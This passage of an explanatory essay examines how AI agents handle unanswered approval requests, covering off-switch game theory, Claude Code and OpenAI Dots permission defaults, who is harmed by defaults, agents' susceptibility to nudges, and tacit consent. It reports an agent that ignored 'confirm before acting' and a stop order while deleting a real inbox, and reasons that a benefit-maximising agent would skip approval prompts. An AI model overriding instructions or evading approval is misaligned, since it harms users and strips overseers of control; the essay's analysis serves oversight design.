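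An agent can most easily require a choice when the user is present and wants the task finished. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when several options fit a request. In an earlier trial with an ordinary agent, 13 percent of feasible tasks had several such options, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. Someone who asked for the cheapest sparkling water, for example, never learned that other flavours cost the same. Ten people who tried Morae completed more tasks with it than with other agents and made choices that suited them better. Pausing causes little delay here because the shopper is waiting for a result. If the user had gone to bed expecting the agent to finish overnight, a pause could delay the task until morning.

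### Letting a person stop the machine

The calculations so far assume that the agent will follow whichever design its developer chooses. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a machine that aims to benefit a person would have reason to let that person stop it. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

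The person knows the action's value to them, *U*, but the machine has only a range of estimates. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and let E stand for an expected value. The machine's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A rational person allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Waiting then keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so Δ can't be negative. Δ is positive whenever, by the machine's estimate, *U* could be either positive or negative. For the subscription without an undo option, waiting for a rational person to decide is worth $9, switching off is worth nothing, and acting immediately loses $11.

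The machine benefits from letting a person stop it because it is uncertain whether its action is good. If it were sure, the person could only approve what it would have done anyway or stop it by mistake. But making a machine as uncertain as possible makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

The person also has to be reasonably good at judging the action. If the machine's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

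Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) measures how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the person responds to the action's real value. The second is the expected loss if the person overruled the machine at random. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little uncertainty about what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

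### When the person isn't watching

A silent user's response doesn't depend on *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for a response unrelated to *U* can't be better than the best of the other options. A machine that expects silence therefore has no reason to wait in case the user switches it off.

Asking can be worse than acting when the user replies only some of the time. With the undo option, cancelling without notice is worth $5, but asking first is worth only $2.70 if the chance of a reply is 30 percent. An agent that only maximised the user's expected benefit would therefore bypass the approval prompt. Asking first would be better only if the chance of a reply rose above 56 percent.

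Act-unless-stopped is worth $6.20, so it doesn't create this problem here. More generally, if the agent responds to silence by doing what it would have done without asking, a correct reply can only improve the result. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user, if messages and delays cost nothing.

This seems to favour choosing whichever default has the higher expected value, but the agent's estimates may be wrong. An agent that overestimates *q* will judge acting to be beneficial when it is harmful, and an inattentive user won't correct it. A developer who doubts the estimates can reasonably keep ask-first even when the agent calculates that acting is better. The developer should then block the action through permissions that the agent can't change, rather than rely on the agent's incentives to make it wait.

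Even an attentive, rational user may not be the best person to decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the agent knows which of the two the deletion code was written for. Each combination is equally likely, with these values for running the code:

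| Operating system | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Their best policy is then to refuse if they have the old system and approve if they have the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the agent instead asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75, because the worst the old code can do is fail harmlessly. Skipping some questions helps here even though the person is paying full attention and answering takes no effort.

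A person who is paying attention may also trust the agent too much to check. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator gains 430 if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it's damaged. The robot's sensors can detect the damage, but the operator knows only that there is a 30 percent chance of it. The grab's expected value to her is therefore 49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked.

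Suppose the shelf is damaged. The robot in this game can only proceed or ask, and asking adds 100 to the loss. Because the operator would approve the grab anyway, asking would increase the loss without preventing the accident, so the robot proceeds and the stack falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a danger, the operator will stop the grab, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. If the robot asked before every grab, its questions would not warn her of danger. Tong shows that the operator can also learn to check more often over repeated rounds, as she sees the results of earlier grabs and learns what the robot's questions mean.

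## What agents do when no answer comes

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a weekend trip and then goes to bed. The agent has to choose a flight, pay for a nonrefundable ticket, hold a hotel room and give the airline the user's passport details. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) built a prototype around this task in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*. The user decides which kinds of action the agent may take alone, and the agent must ask about any kind the user hasn't decided on.

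Suppose an agent finds a good fare at two in the morning and asks the user whether to buy the ticket, but gets no reply. If the agent waits, the user keeps the decision but may lose the fare. A late answer can also be out of date. If the user says "yes" at eight, they are approving the price from two, so the agent has to check that the offer still stands and ask again if it doesn't.

The agent could take only the reversible steps, holding the room and filling in the passenger form without sending it. This is often the best thing to do overnight. But holds expire, and someone has to release the room if the user decides not to travel. If the agent instead buys the ticket, the user gets the fare but pays for any mistake about the dates.

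Refusing, unlike waiting, settles the question. The agent records that it didn't buy the ticket and continues with any work that doesn't depend on it. The user wakes up without a ticket but knows that it wasn't bought.

Finally, the agent can pass the decision to another checker, such as a second program or a colleague. The checker may know less about the task than the user does, and may not answer either, so adding checkers doesn't remove the need for a default. In Claude Code's auto mode, when Anthropic's servers review an action and return no verdict, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it can stop the agent's current turn.

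### Rules for an absent user

Kochar and colleagues propose that when a user isn't there to give instructions, an agent should either put the decision where the user will find it or decline to act. Under their rule, users can let the agent handle some kinds of task alone, defined by how sensitive the data is, how much is at stake, or whether the result can be reversed. The agent must not form a preference on the user's behalf.

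This rule can conflict with the calculations in the previous section. There, if the merchant offered an undo, cancelling a subscription unless the user objected was worth more than asking first. Under the rule, the agent would let the subscription renew unless the user had already listed cancellations among the tasks it may do alone. Kochar and colleagues treat privacy as a protection of personal autonomy, so they care about who decides as well as how much money the decision saves.

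The rule works better for passports than for subscriptions. Asking the user about a renewal doesn't delay it, and the user may not see the question until after the subscription has renewed. Sorting tasks in advance would help if users did it, but most of the standing rules in Yan's study were just instructions to ask.

Silence also matters when a product changes. In another prototype by Kochar and colleagues, a user agrees to let an assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool for sending email and another that tracks the user's behaviour. Without a check, the assistant could use both immediately, as if the original consent covered them. The prototype keeps them off until the user approves, so if the user ignores the update, the assistant can still only read files and search the web.

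Developers mostly set their rules by type of action. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes three such rules in an earlier product. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before consequential actions such as purchases, and required users to actively supervise certain critical tasks such as sending email. It also trained the agent to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, which is the only one of the three rules that works the same way whether or not the user is there.

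The post, which OpenAI now marks as outdated, doesn't say how long the agent would wait for permission. Users could interrupt a task, ask for a progress summary, or stop the task and keep the partial results, but all of these controls require the user to act.

Auto mode nudges Claude Code to keep working without stopping for clarification, unless the user's request explicitly relies on it, so fewer questions go unanswered. This saves time when the user is away, but the agent has to guess more often. The classifier is meant to catch dangerous actions, so it isn't designed to flag a wrong choice between two harmless designs, even if the agent spends all night building the wrong one.

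Auto mode also makes it easier for users to forbid an action than to allow one. If a user writes "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't upload its changes, the classifier blocks uploads that it would normally permit. To allow a force push, which can overwrite other people's work, the user has to name the specific branch. Writing "you can force-push" isn't enough, and the approval normally covers only that one action. When the user's words are vague, both rules keep the agent from acting.

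### Product settings in late 2026

OpenAI's Dots respond to a user's silence differently depending on what they are about to do. When the user isn't working with a dot, it looks for ways to help by reading connected apps with read-only tools, according to OpenAI's description as quoted by Reynar. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that Dots can also run scheduled checks between conversations.

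A read-only tool can't delete or send messages, so it is a sensible choice for an agent that nobody is watching. But it can still read things the user doesn't want it to read. In Yan's study, participants who were asked first refused about two thirds of requests to read their private messages, and once a company's systems have read a message, that can't be undone. Kochar and colleagues would allow agents to run in the background only if the user had actively chosen this.

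Sensitive actions require approval, Keverenge reports. For other actions, users can choose what a dot does on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists Custom Rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

Purchases have a stricter control. Each time a dot buys something through ChatGPT Wallet, the user has to pass a Face ID check, and the dot never sees the card number (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The check confirms that the user is present, but they can pass it without reading the price. Someone who is asleep or in hospital can't easily pass it, so if they don't respond, the purchase doesn't go through.

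Kochar and colleagues describe both Dots and Muse, Meta's personal agent, as able to find the best flight connection and book it without supervision. However, a dot that pays through Wallet could search all night unsupervised but would still have to stop for approval before paying.

An organisation's members may gain access to Dots simply because an administrator doesn't act. OpenAI's help page says Dots become available by default in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces from November 18, 2026, unless the administrator opts out. Ortiz gives January 13 as the date when OpenAI turns them on for enterprise teams. The two dates may refer to different steps, but OpenAI's page is the better source for its own schedule. Making Dots available doesn't activate them, since the help page describes each member creating their own.

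Claude Code has the widest range of published settings. The table shows what generally happens in each mode if an action would need the user's approval and the user says nothing.

| Mode | Result of silence |
|---|---|
| Manual, with a user at the terminal | The action waits at the prompt |
| Manual, in a scripted run | Claude Code denies the action |
| Plan | The agent can research, but its edits wait until the user approves the plan |
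| Accept edits | Edits and common file commands, including deletions, go ahead in the project folder, while most other actions wait |
| Auto | The classifier decides, and Claude Code denies the action if there is no verdict |
| Don't ask | Claude Code denies the action immediately |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything goes ahead |

"Don't ask" is one of the strictest modes, though its name sounds permissive. It denies any action that would otherwise need the user's approval, and it blocks the tool that the agent uses to ask questions. Read-only commands still run, as do actions that an existing rule allows. Anthropic recommends this mode for automated pipelines and restricted environments, where people decide beforehand what the agent may do.

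The two rows for Manual show that the same mode can handle a missing answer differently depending on how the agent is run. A scripted run has nobody to prompt, so Claude Code denies actions that need approval unless a rule or another program has approved them. An action that a developer approved by hand during testing will therefore fail in a scheduled overnight run unless the developer sets up one of these forms of approval.

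In auto mode, Claude Code asks an interactive user for permission the first time the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder. In scripted and background sessions, the agent reads the file without asking, unless the user has already blocked such reads. Like OpenAI with Dots, Anthropic lets an agent read when the user hasn't answered, but not make a riskier change.

In auto mode, Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions, and a user who comes back can approve one so that the agent may try it again. If the user checks the list before any deadline passes, the block only delays the task.

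### Defaults that companies don't document

Users can't agree to a default they don't know about, and companies often fail to document theirs. In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues audited 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies, chosen from rankings of the largest technology firms, the most valuable AI firms and the most used chatbots. They read privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation, and listed every control that let someone stop or limit a data practice or an AI behaviour. An AI model helped find the pages and sort the controls, and the researchers reviewed its work.

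Of the 788 such settings and actions found across the products, only 40 percent had a documented default. Among opt-outs that users have to request from the company, 19 percent did.

These figures describe settings rather than products, and many of the settings concern data use, such as whether a company may train its models on conversations. They don't measure how often an agent acts without a reply. A settings screen may show a default that the help pages leave out. The researchers viewed everything from the United States and may have missed pages that require a login. Even so, someone deciding whether to sign up often can't find out from the documentation what a product will do.

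Only 6 of the 30 products had a documented way to opt out of human review, in which the company's employees or contractors read what users write. With the other 24, users who dislike the practice apparently get the same result as users who never think about it, unless they stop using the product.

### How a stop succeeds or fails

When a system acts unless stopped, a user can prevent an unwanted action only if the system sends a notice, the user sees it, understands it and objects, and the objection takes effect before the harm is done. The chance of this is the product of the five steps' probabilities, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

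In an invented example, an agent notifies users who would want to stop a particular action. The notice reaches 95 percent of them, 60 percent of recipients see it in time, and 90 percent of those understand it. Of the users who understand it, 80 percent object, and 90 percent of their objections take effect soon enough. Only 37 percent of the users would then stop the action, although four of the five steps work at least 80 percent of the time. Making every objection effective would raise that to 41 percent, while getting 90 percent of recipients to see the notice in time would raise it to 55 percent.

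Sometimes an agent keeps acting even after the user objects. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Both her instruction to ask first and her order to stop failed, even though she noticed and understood what was happening and objected, which is more than most passive users would do.

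Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. An agent receives "confirm before acting" as text, along with the emails and everything else it reads, and may fail to follow it. An approval prompt built into the software is enforced, because the deletion can't run until the user answers.

An agent can also lose an instruction it had been following, as Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", a classifier blocks deployment until the user lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the condition has been met. But the classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation at every check, because it isn't stored as a rule. When Claude Code compacts a long conversation to save space, it may remove the message that contained the restriction. Anthropic advises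 users who need a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which applies in every mode.

A fast agent can also do a lot of damage before the user stops it. If it deletes four messages a second and the user takes a minute to notice the problem and find the stop button, it will have deleted 240 messages. If the mail service let the agent delete only 20 messages per approval, the user would lose at most 20 before being asked again, even if the stop button didn't work. This limit would protect users who are away as well as those who are slow to respond.

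A stop instruction may also have to reach more than one agent. In an example from Kochar and colleagues, the agent that the user talks to passes the trip to a travel agent program, which contacts a booking system and sends the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent. The user typically knows only about the first agent. Stopping it won't cancel a room that another agent has already booked, and may not prevent a booking that another agent is about to make. In several of the prototypes, the software attaches the user's privacy preferences to the messages and requests that agents send on. A stop instruction would need to be passed on in much the same way, and every agent would have to obey it.

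### Notice, objection windows, undo and records

Notice helps users who would not otherwise learn of the action, but its form affects how many of them see it. When auto mode first becomes someone's starting mode, Claude Code shows a message once at the top of a terminal session, where it can scroll out of sight. In the extension for the code editor VS Code, the same notice stays on the screen until the user dismisses it. That is better for someone who is away when it appears, though users can dismiss it without understanding it. The new activity view for Dots, which Ortiz describes, lets users monitor, stop or redirect background tasks, but it helps only those who open it.

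An objection window gives people time to see the notice and think about it. It doesn't help anyone who is away the whole time, and an outside deadline, such as a subscription's renewal date, often limits how long it can last. Something other than the agent also has to enforce the window, because an agent that ignored "confirm before acting" might also have ignored an instruction to wait an hour. A mail service that holds every deletion for an hour would have given the safety researcher a chance to intervene.

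Undo lets users recover after an action has taken effect, so it can help when all of this has failed. Users don't have to react quickly, as long as they notice what the agent did. Undo can bring back a deleted file if the system kept a copy. It can't take back passport details from everyone who received them, and the buyer of a non-refundable ticket gets money back only if the airline makes an exception. For such actions, the agent needs a safeguard beforehand, such as asking for approval or refusing to act.

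Undoing an agent's action often depends on having a record of it, since nobody can restore a message without knowing that the agent deleted it. A good record also shows which step failed. If it includes the times of the notice, any objection and the action, an investigator can tell whether the user never replied or the agent ignored the reply.

A record of everything an agent has done for someone reveals a great deal about them. Kochar and colleagues propose that agents create and keep such records only as far as the task requires, unless the law requires more. They also point out that deployers and regulators need to see which agent acted, and for whom, to assign responsibility. These aims conflict when a user discovers in March that an agent cancelled something in January, because the record may be gone by then. Under their proposal, users could ask for their data to remain visible to them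 after a task ends. A passive user wouldn't have asked, so they might have no record of what the agent did while they were silent.

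## Who gains and who loses from a default

A default that makes users better off on average can still leave some of them much worse off. In the subscription example, when the merchant offered an undo, act-unless-stopped was worth an average of $3.50 more per user than ask-first. No individual user gains $3.50, so we need to look separately at those who gain and those who lose.

### A million subscribers

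Suppose a million people use the agent and, as before, 90 percent of them want to cancel and 30 percent reply. Those who reply get what they want under either design. Of the 700,000 who stay silent, 630,000 want to cancel, and each of them gains $10 under act-unless-stopped. The other 70,000 want to keep the subscription and lose an average of $40. The gains total $6.3 million and the losses $2.8 million, so users as a whole are $3.5 million better off.

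The $40 is also an average. Four in five of these people, or 56,000, undo the mistake and lose nothing. The other 14,000, who make up 1.4 percent of users, bear the entire loss at $200 each.

Ask-first also harms people who did nothing, because 630,000 of them keep paying $10 for a service they don't want. The developer is choosing between many people losing $10 each and a few losing $200 each. The total loss is smaller under act-unless-stopped, but each dollar may matter more to someone who loses $200 than to someone who loses $10. If it matters more than 2.25 times as much, ask-first is the better default.

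In these figures, everyone is equally likely to reply and to undo a mistake. Suppose instead that half the users have plenty of time and understand the agent's messages easily, while the other half work long shifts, share a phone or struggle with the language. The overall rates stay the same, but the two groups fare very differently.

| | Users with more time and access | Users with less time and access |
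|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share who reply | 50% | 10% |
| Silent users who want to cancel | 225,000 | 405,000 |
| Silent users who want to keep the subscription | 25,000 | 45,000 |
| Share of mistaken cancellations that users undo | 98% | 70% |
| Users who lose $200 | 500 | 13,500 |
| Net gain for the group | $2.15 million | $1.35 million |

The group with less time and access now bears 96 percent of the losses, because whatever stops people from replying also tends to stop them from undoing a mistake. It still gains overall, since it also contains most of the people the agent saves from unwanted charges. But if its members undid only half of the mistaken cancellations, the group would lose $450,000 overall. Users as a whole would still gain $1.7 million, so a developer who looked only at that total would think the default was working.

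### Whom defaults affect most

In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) tested who is most influenced by defaults. They asked 825 people five questions about money, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. Each question had a correct answer. The researchers sometimes preselected that answer, sometimes a wrong one, and sometimes nothing. Participants chose correctly 78 percent of the time with a correct default, 71 percent with no default and 62 percent with a wrong one.

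The default effect was more than twice as large in the half of the sample with lower socioeconomic status, measured by education, income and occupation. A good default therefore narrowed the gap between the two halves, while a bad one left it wide. The same pattern appeared for questions with no right answer, such as which laptop to buy. For the other questions, some of the difference could arise because people who already know the right answer don't need help.

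Knowledge seems to explain most of the difference between status groups. Once the team accounted for financial knowledge and skill with numbers, status barely changed how much the defaults influenced people. In a later experiment about COVID-19 precautions, financial knowledge didn't protect people from defaults, but skill with health-related numbers did. Someone who ignores a bank's preselected option might therefore still accept a hospital's. In the last experiment, status made no detectable difference, while the default effect was over five times as large among people with below-average financial knowledge.

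Participants didn't anticipate this influence. They predicted they would answer correctly 65 percent of the time with a good default and 64 percent with a bad one. A developer therefore can't find the most affected users by asking people how much a default would sway them.

Most of these choices had little or nothing at stake, but the pattern is similar for pensions. Mrkva and colleagues also examined survey answers from 753 Americans whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a retirement plan. Those of lower status were more likely to report keeping the default settings. At the British firm with the 12 percent default, lower-paid employees were also more likely to stay at a rate that probably didn't suit them.

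In Germany, people with a "mini-job" (one paying up to €450 a month in 2013) can choose whether to pay into the public pension. Workers who started a mini-job before 2013 had to opt in, while those who started later were enrolled unless they opted out using a one-page form. Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter (2026), in *Opt-in or Opt-out?*, found that the change raised enrolment in the first month of a job by 23 percentage points, from about 6 percent. Most people enrolled by default still opted out immediately. About a quarter of the workers surveyed were wrong about whether they were enrolled, and the default effect was almost twice as large for them.

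Many of these workers had little to gain from enrolling. Someone earning €450 a month paid €17.50 a month, and a year of these payments added about 90 cents a month to their eventual pension. At 2013 pension values, they would need nearly twenty years of retirement to get the money back. Some workers gain far more, because the payments help them reach the 35 years of contributions required for early retirement. But about half of the surveyed workers were short of cash, and those workers weren't significantly more likely to opt out. As a result, 49 percent of those enrolled after the reform may have needed the money at the time.

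The people most affected by a default can depend on which option it sets, and they aren't always those on low incomes. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* reports a randomised survey in the Netherlands that tested two defaults, suspending pension contributions for three years and doubling them. Each raised the share choosing the default option by 22 percentage points. The suspension default mostly influenced people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling default mostly influenced patient people, people who don't procrastinate and, above all, impulsive people. A developer who has tested a default of asking users first therefore can't assume that a default of acting unless stopped would influence the same users.

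In their study of subscriptions, Einav and colleagues looked separately at the 1.4 percent of cardholders who had ever taken a cash advance on their card, an expensive way to borrow that may indicate low financial sophistication. Sellers gained considerably more from these customers' failure to cancel than from other customers'. The economists found no meaningful differences by the demographics of the area where cardholders shopped most, though an area's demographics are a rough guide to any one person's situation.

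### One mistake repeated for everyone

When 700,000 people decide for themselves, they make different mistakes at different times. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the number of mistakes will almost certainly be within a thousand of 70,000. Suppose instead that one agent decides for all of them and has a 10 percent chance of misreading the merchant's terms, which would make every cancellation a mistake. The expected number is still 70,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 700,000.

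The option to undo a default can fail when everyone needs it at once. A merchant whose staff can restore 500 accounts a day would need 140 days to restore 70,000, and some customers would give up waiting. Calculating a default's effect on a single user leaves out this delay, because one person's request adds almost nothing to the queue.

Shared mistakes are, however, easier to detect and correct. A developer can fix a bad default for everyone with one update, but can't do much about 70,000 separate misunderstandings. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) points out that companies can change cloud software overnight for all their users. They could instead try a new default on 1 percent of users and wait until the next bills arrive. This would probably reveal a mistake that affects everyone, but could easily miss harm to a small group, such as the 140 or so subscribers in a trial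 of 10,000 who would lose $200.

### How defaults favour the companies that set them

Companies often choose defaults that make them money. Einav and colleagues estimate that subscribers' inattention adds between 14 and 230 percent to what sellers earn from their initial subscribers, depending on the service. At the service with the largest increase, the average customer stays for 14.2 months but would leave after 3.9 if they were always paying attention. Requiring customers to actively renew every six months would remove nearly half of the extra revenue across the ten services, assuming prices and sign-ups didn't change. A company that profits from inattention has little reason to require this voluntarily.

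Customers can resist to some extent by not signing up. The economists cite an experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people subscribed when the subscription renewed automatically, so some of those who declined evidently expected to forget to cancel. But automatic renewal won't deter people who don't expect to forget.

The company that offers the agent may have its own reasons to prefer one default. Suppose it keeps a fifth of every $10 charge its agent prevents. Under act-unless-stopped, it would earn $1.4 million from the 700,000 silent users, including $140,000 from cancelling subscriptions people wanted to keep. If merchants instead paid the company for each customer who stayed, it would earn more under ask-first.

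Companies also use defaults to promote new features. Beignon and colleagues collected 90 examples of AI features in 53 programs that had previously worked without generative AI. Notion, a note-taking program, added an AI summary field to every new database by default. Strava, a sports-tracking app, introduced AI comments on people's activities and gave them no way to turn the comments off. The researchers argue that wider use helps companies justify higher prices. Their examples came mostly from software they and their contacts used, so the sample can't show how common these defaults are.

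Some of the harm falls on people who don't use the software. Running AI features takes electricity and water, and the resulting emissions affect everyone. Beignon and colleagues don't measure how much of this comes from features that are on by default.

A subscription agent can also affect third parties. If it cancels a service that the user's partner watches, the partner loses access without having received a message. The merchant loses the $10 that the user saves. Few people will mind that loss if nobody was using the service, but the merchant might raise its prices to make up for it, and the people who do use the service would then pay more.

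### When agents accept a website's defaults

An agent that acts for a passive user also encounters other companies' defaults. Suppose the merchant's cancellation page preselects "pause for three months" instead of "cancel". If the agent clicks "continue" without changing this, the charges will resume in three months. The agent may report that it has finished the job, and a user who ignored its first message is unlikely to check.

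Language models seem prone to accepting defaults. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that people had played in an earlier study. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is in them. In half the rounds, one basket is the default. People chose that basket 88 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when it wasn't the default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default essentially every time.

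Accepting the default was usually a good strategy, because the default basket had the most prizes. Without a default, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points, fewer than random choice would have earned, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 163. With a default, both averaged about 179. The good default closed the gap between weak and strong models, much as it had narrowed the gap between people in the financial questions. But most of the eight models accepted the default about as readily when another basket was better. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

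Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested more recent models on a task closer to real shopping. They sent 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online grocery shop. In each of six categories, the agents had to pick which of two products they preferred. The shop had already selected one of the two for some agents, and labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction for others. The researchers also either turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to high. The table shows how often agents chose the product that the shop was promoting.

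| What the shop did | Reasoning off | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected the product | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled it as having the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning made agents less likely to keep the default but more likely to follow other customers, though models differed a lot. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 percent of the time, down from 84 percent, so the default no longer influenced it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99 percent of the time with high reasoning, up from 91 percent without.

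The experiment doesn't show that these agents would accept a default that harms the user. They had no information about what the user liked, so keeping the preselected product was a reasonable way to choose between two similar ones. Following a satisfaction rating is also sensible if the rating is honest. But an agent may trust a dishonest shop just as much, and the study didn't test whether agents could tell honest shops from dishonest ones.

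If shopping agents can't resist a trick, it could work on a very large number of users. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the satisfaction label 100 percent of the time, with or without reasoning. Human shoppers vary in what persuades them, but a shop that finds a label that works on one copy of a model can expect it to work on the others. Preselection also had a stronger effect on the smaller models than on the larger ones, though Halimeh and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference and treat it as tentative. If companies use smaller models for their free plans, the people who pay least for an agent may end up with the most unwanted extras.

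They suggest that websites could mark preselected options in a form that software can recognise, and that agents could check important choices against the user's criteria before acting. The second measure seems more promising because it doesn't need the cooperation of a shop that profits from the default. For example, an agent cancelling a subscription could look for an end date on the account page before reporting that the subscription is cancelled.

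### Personalised defaults

A developer can set different defaults for different users. Suppose the agent can tell from card statements that some users pay less than the merchant's current price, which suggests that they would lose something by cancelling. It asks these users before cancelling, and cancels for everyone else unless they object. Suppose this rule picks out 80 percent of the silent users who want to keep the subscription, and wrongly picks out 10 percent of those who want to cancel.

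| | Act-unless-stopped for everyone | Personalised default |
|---|---|---|
| Silent users whom the agent saves from an unwanted charge | 630,000 | 567,000 |
| Silent users who get an unwanted cancellation | 70,000 | 14,000 |
| Users who lose $200 | 14,000 | 2,800 |
| Net gain compared with asking everyone first | $3.5 million | $5.1 million |

Among the silent users for whom the agent would still cancel, 97.6 percent want it to. That is above the 95.2 percent threshold from the earlier calculation, so cancelling would be the better default for them even if the merchant offered no way to undo it.

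Mrkva and colleagues describe a carmaker whose website used to start every customer with a basic model. Tailoring the starting model to different types of customer raised the company's profits and also benefited the customers. Personalised defaults work well when a company earns more by giving people what they want, which isn't true of a merchant that profits from forgotten subscriptions.

The main difficulty is getting the right information. Germany's pension insurer has contribution records, so it could automatically enrol only workers close to qualifying for early retirement. But Bucher-Koenen and colleagues needed a survey to find out who was short of cash. Similarly, a card statement shows what someone pays for a video service but not whether their children watch it every evening.

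An agent could look for clues in the user's messages, but many people wouldn't want that, as the refusals in Yan's study suggest. Its guesses will also tend to be worst for people who rarely use it, since it knows least about them, and they may be the least likely to notice a mistake. A company that can predict who will miss these mistakes can use the same method to find customers who would miss a price rise.

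The developer could make it easier to reply by sending the question by text message, in the user's own language, and accepting a one-word answer. This doesn't require the agent to guess what anyone wants. In the earlier example, if these changes raised the reply rate from 10 to 30 percent among users with less time and access, 3,000 fewer of them would lose $200.

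## When silence counts as consent

In the last example, 97.6 percent of the silent users for whom the agent cancelled wanted the cancellation. That makes the default accurate, but it doesn't show that any of them agreed to it. Whether someone's silence amounts to agreement depends on what they knew and how easily they could have objected.

### The board meeting

The philosopher A. John Simmons set out the best-known test in a 1976 paper on political obligation and repeated it in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). In his example, a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday. He asks for objections and nobody speaks. Simmons holds that the members have consented, which gives the chairman the right to move the meeting, a right he normally lacks, and obliges the members to attend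 on Tuesday.

This consent is *tacit* because the members express it by staying silent, but it binds them as firmly as if they had all shouted "aye". Simmons gives five conditions for treating silence this way:

1. The person knows that their consent is at issue, so they must be awake and aware of what is happening.
2. They have a definite and reasonably long period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
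3. They know when that period ends.
4. The way to object is reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting wouldn't have extremely harmful consequences for them.

The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from a misunderstanding. The fourth would fail if members could object only by turning a perfect back handspring. The fifth would fail if the chairman were also the local magistrate and jailed anyone who disagreed. Nervousness about speaking up doesn't by itself stop silence from counting as consent. Simmons admits that the last condition is debatable, since we could instead say that a frightened member consents but isn't bound. The member has no obligation on either view.

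### Testing four agent designs

The table applies these conditions to four ways in which a subscription agent might come to cancel something without a reply.

| Condition | Buried setting | Notice with a countdown | Standing instruction | Repeated past acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is at issue | No | Yes, if they read the notice | Yes, when they give the instruction | No |
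| Has a definite period to object | No | Yes, if the countdown is long enough | Not for each action | No |
| Knows when it ends | No | Yes | Not for each action | No |
| Can object easily | Only if they find the setting | Yes, if a short reply is enough | Yes, if they can easily withdraw it | Only after the action |
| Can object without grave cost | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Suppose the agent comes with "cancel unused subscriptions" switched on, four menus deep. A user who has never opened that menu hasn't consented to the cancellations. Mentioning the setting in the terms of service doesn't change this, because users can't consent to a setting they don't know about.

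A message such as "I'll cancel your video subscription at 6 p.m. on Thursday unless you reply 'keep'" can meet all five conditions. It resembles the chairman's question, except that the chairman can see who is in the room. A user who reads the message, is happy with the cancellation and lets the deadline pass has consented, while absent and inattentive users haven't. An undecided user who deliberately lets the deadline pass has also consented, like a board member who keeps quiet despite private doubts. One who meant to reply but forgot hasn't consented, and the agent can't tell any of these users apart.

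A board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement can hardly complain later. The chairman spoke clearly and had every reason to think everyone agreed, and board members have a duty to pay attention at meetings. Someone who gets thirty notifications a day has no similar duty to read the one from their agent, so the same argument doesn't show that inattentive users should be bound by their silence.

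A user who gives a standing instruction has consented in words, so the agent doesn't need to rely on their later silence. The hard part is deciding whether the instruction covers the case at hand.

Repeated approval is weaker evidence of consent to later actions than it looks. Suppose a user has approved twelve cancellations, and each approval covered only one. If nobody told the user that the agent would stop asking after the twelfth, they had no chance to object to the thirteenth.

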